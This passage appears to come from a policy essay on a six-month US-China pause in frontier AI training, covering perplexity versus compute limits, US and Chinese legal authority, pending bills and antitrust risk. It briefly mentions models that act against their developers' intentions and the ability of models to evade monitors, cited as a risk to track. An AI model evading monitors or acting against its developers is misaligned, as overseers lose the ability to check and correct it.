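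A perplexity limit, unlike a compute limit, does not loosen as training methods improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") gives his examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability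 score (137 against 149), so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside. His third worry is that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

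The first objection may be less damaging than it sounds. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, six months under a perplexity limit would still allow roughly three months' worth of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, since companies under a limit would put all their effort into post-training.

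Scores per token are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's log probabilities sum to −200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, it scores 0.80. If the other splits it into 300, it scores 0.67, which is already past Pachocki's window. Testers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a mix of English and Chinese text that none of the models had seen in training.

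OpenAI did not offer perplexity as a way to stop. Its follow-up essay of November 30, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It proposes limits that evolve, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new step. Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but neither of the OpenAI essay's two principles includes a number.

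| Definition of stopping | What companies could still do | How easily inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute limit | Improve existing models with smaller runs | Fairly easily at declared sites |
| Freeze on releases | Train stronger models and use them privately | Very easily |
| Ban on automated AI research | Train larger models with human researchers | With great difficulty |
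| Perplexity limit | Improve models by reinforcement learning | Only by testing each base model |

For a six-month pause, a compute limit of about 10^25 FLOP is probably the best main rule, and a release freeze would be easy to add. As a check, testers could measure the perplexity of each company's best base model on the first day and again on the last. A clearly lower score would suggest that training had continued, but the tests would not cover any model a company hid.

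### Dean Ball's questions

A fixed end date settles some of Ball's questions that Marginal Revolution reprinted in March 2026, at least until the two governments discuss renewal.

He first asked what the countries would have to achieve before work could resume. With a fixed end date, they would not have to achieve anything, because companies could resume on day 181. The governments would face the question again at renewal. They could adopt a safety milestone like Pachocki's, but nobody knows how long it would take to invent a better way of monitoring AI, and China might think an open-ended wait would keep it in second place permanently. It would be easier to renew the pause to finish work of known length, such as comparing the remaining declarations or completing a set of trial inspections.

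He then asked who would decide. In July 2026 Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. No such body exists, and a six-month pause does not need one because each government would decide for itself whether to renew.

The pause would end after six months unless both governments agreed to extend it. This rule is clear, but it favors whichever government is keener to resume. If the pause instead continued until both agreed to end it, either could hold the other back indefinitely. A fixed end date would not settle disagreements about compliance, which could arise at any time. A joint commission could discuss them, as one did under the 2013 agreement with Iran, and a dissatisfied government could withhold the next monthly benefit before it considered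 leaving.

Ball also asked whether Washington would need capital controls to keep investors from funding chip factories, data centers and laboratories in third countries. Six months is too short for such investment to matter. The more immediate risk is that an American or Chinese company moves its training to a data center it already uses abroad. The illustrative scope clause would apply to that training because it covers companies based in the two countries wherever their chips are. Investment would become a serious problem if the pause were renewed for years. The Treasury rules cover American investment in Chinese AI, but they would not stop an investor from backing a laboratory in France or the Emirates.

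Ball's question about revoking researchers' passports has a similar answer. For a longer halt, Washington could forbid Americans to do frontier development abroad without stopping them from traveling. The Commerce Department did something similar in October 2022, when it required Americans to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China. Such a ban would still restrict where people may work, so Ball's worry about adopting the habits of autocracies remains. His last question is whether every country able to host large data centers should sign. Two countries are enough for six months, but a renewal lasting years would need more.

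### What an American president could promise

A president can make an international agreement in several ways. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Barack Obama signed the New START nuclear treaty in April 2010, and the Senate approved it about eight months later, in late December, so Senate approval could take longer than a six-month pause.

An executive agreement needs only the president's signature, though the president must report it to Congress. It can bind the United States internationally, but the next president can usually withdraw from it. A less formal option is a political commitment with no legal force, like the "voluntary measures" of the 2013 arrangement with Iran. Either would be quick enough to arrange for a six-month pause.

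Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, only a treaty or a new law may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Opponents would cite the act if a pause covered classified models. Excluding those models would remove the objection, but it would also let each side continue frontier development in classified programs.

The larger problem is domestic. When a president promises that American companies will stop training, the promise does not by itself oblige the companies to obey. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who ordered a halt to private training would have to find that authority in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes:

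- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in an emergency, but only where a foreign country or person has an interest in them. An American company training a model on its own chips in Texas may not qualify.
- The Defense Production Act, whose main powers Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president direct materials and facilities toward national defense. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Using it to stop the runs would be a much bigger stretch.
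- Export controls can keep chips and model weights from leaving the country, or from reaching foreigners inside it. They do not cover Americans training a model at home.

None of these is a clear power to halt training, and a company could ask a court to suspend an order to stop. In a six-month pause, even a temporary injunction would do a lot of damage, because China would have stopped while an American company continued.

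The president could instead ask companies for their consent. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, according to *What's In A Name?*, a November 2026 analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On December 3, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The administration was to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could further the Accord's goals.

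The Accord would be a convenient place to add a 180-day halt, because most of the companies that matter are already involved and the auditors could check it. But Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies Reuters named, and the Accord's commitments are voluntary, so the Chinese government would reasonably ask what would happen if one of the six changed its mind.

### The bills in Congress

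A short law would be a firmer basis. In June 2026 Congress was considering a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI offered a blueprint for turning state AI laws into federal ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. By December there were stronger proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

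| Proposal | Main difference | Use for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Little beyond blocking particular models |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Could support a release freeze |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Could support a limit on training |

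The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a pause would need. Its evaluators could do much of the checking on the American side, and its power to limit the growth of capabilities might extend to stopping that growth for a time. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it would not help a president who wanted a pause in 2027 unless Congress brought them forward. The other two are less useful because they would let a regulator block a model only after the company had trained it.

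Congress could also pass a narrower law authorizing the president to forbid training above a stated limit for 180 days, provided that China had accepted the same limit. The law could allow the president to admit foreign inspectors as well. Members who would oppose a permanent regulator might support a law that expired on a fixed date. Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with domestic regulation. A president who already had the power to stop American companies from training above the limit could make Beijing a more believable offer.

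### Why the companies cannot simply agree among themselves

A private agreement among the leading companies seems the quickest way to pause, but it would be risky under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. A joint promise not to build better products looks a lot like such an agreement, and good motives may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

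A company can still stop on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Kaplan reads Pachocki's proposal as having each laboratory adopt the common limits individually. That may be legally safer than a joint contract, though a judge could infer an agreement from matching announcements. A legal order to stop would remove most of this risk, since each company would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals.

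As a middle course, the government could sponsor a voluntary agreement among the companies for national defense. A section of the Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out such an agreement. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials have to supervise the companies' meetings, and the attorney general has to find that no arrangement that restricts competition less would serve the purpose. Setting this up could take months, so the government would need to begin before it finished negotiating with China.

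### How Beijing could order a halt

China's leaders could get the legal authority more easily. The Communist Party's top leadership could decide on a pause, and the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve most international agreements. Important treaties go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which usually meets every two months and would be very unlikely to reject one.

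Several bodies would carry out the decision. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers AI services before the public can use them, so it could freeze releases at once. But the 2023 rules behind that system exclude models that a developer does not offer to the public, so they do not cover internal training. The National Development and Reform Commission influences large data centers and their energy use, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the telecommunications and computing industries. The army answers to a separate commission, which would need its own instruction. In practice, officials might give the order by telephoning a dozen companies.

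An unwritten instruction would work quickly, but foreigners could not read it. Between July 2021 and April 2022, Chinese regulators approved no new video games for domestic companies, without formally announcing a freeze. Outsiders inferred the freeze because regulators stopped publishing their usual lists of approvals. A pause in training would be harder to detect this way, since companies do not publish lists of their training runs.

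Stock exchange disclosures could provide some evidence that China had ordered its companies to stop frontier development. Alibaba, Tencent and other AI developers are listed in Hong Kong, where companies must promptly disclose information likely to affect their share price, and such an order would probably qualify. DeepSeek is not listed and has no such duty. Each government could also promise to give the other a copy of its domestic order and the names of the companies that had received it and the official responsible for enforcing it. This would take little effort and would give inspectors specific orders, companies and officials to ask about.

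An order still doesn't prove compliance. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and its recorded share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By September it was back at about 22%, apparently because miners had been hiding their locations. Mining is easier to hide than frontier training because many small operators can do it with a few machines each. But a secret training project might have its government's help, while the miners were defying theirs.
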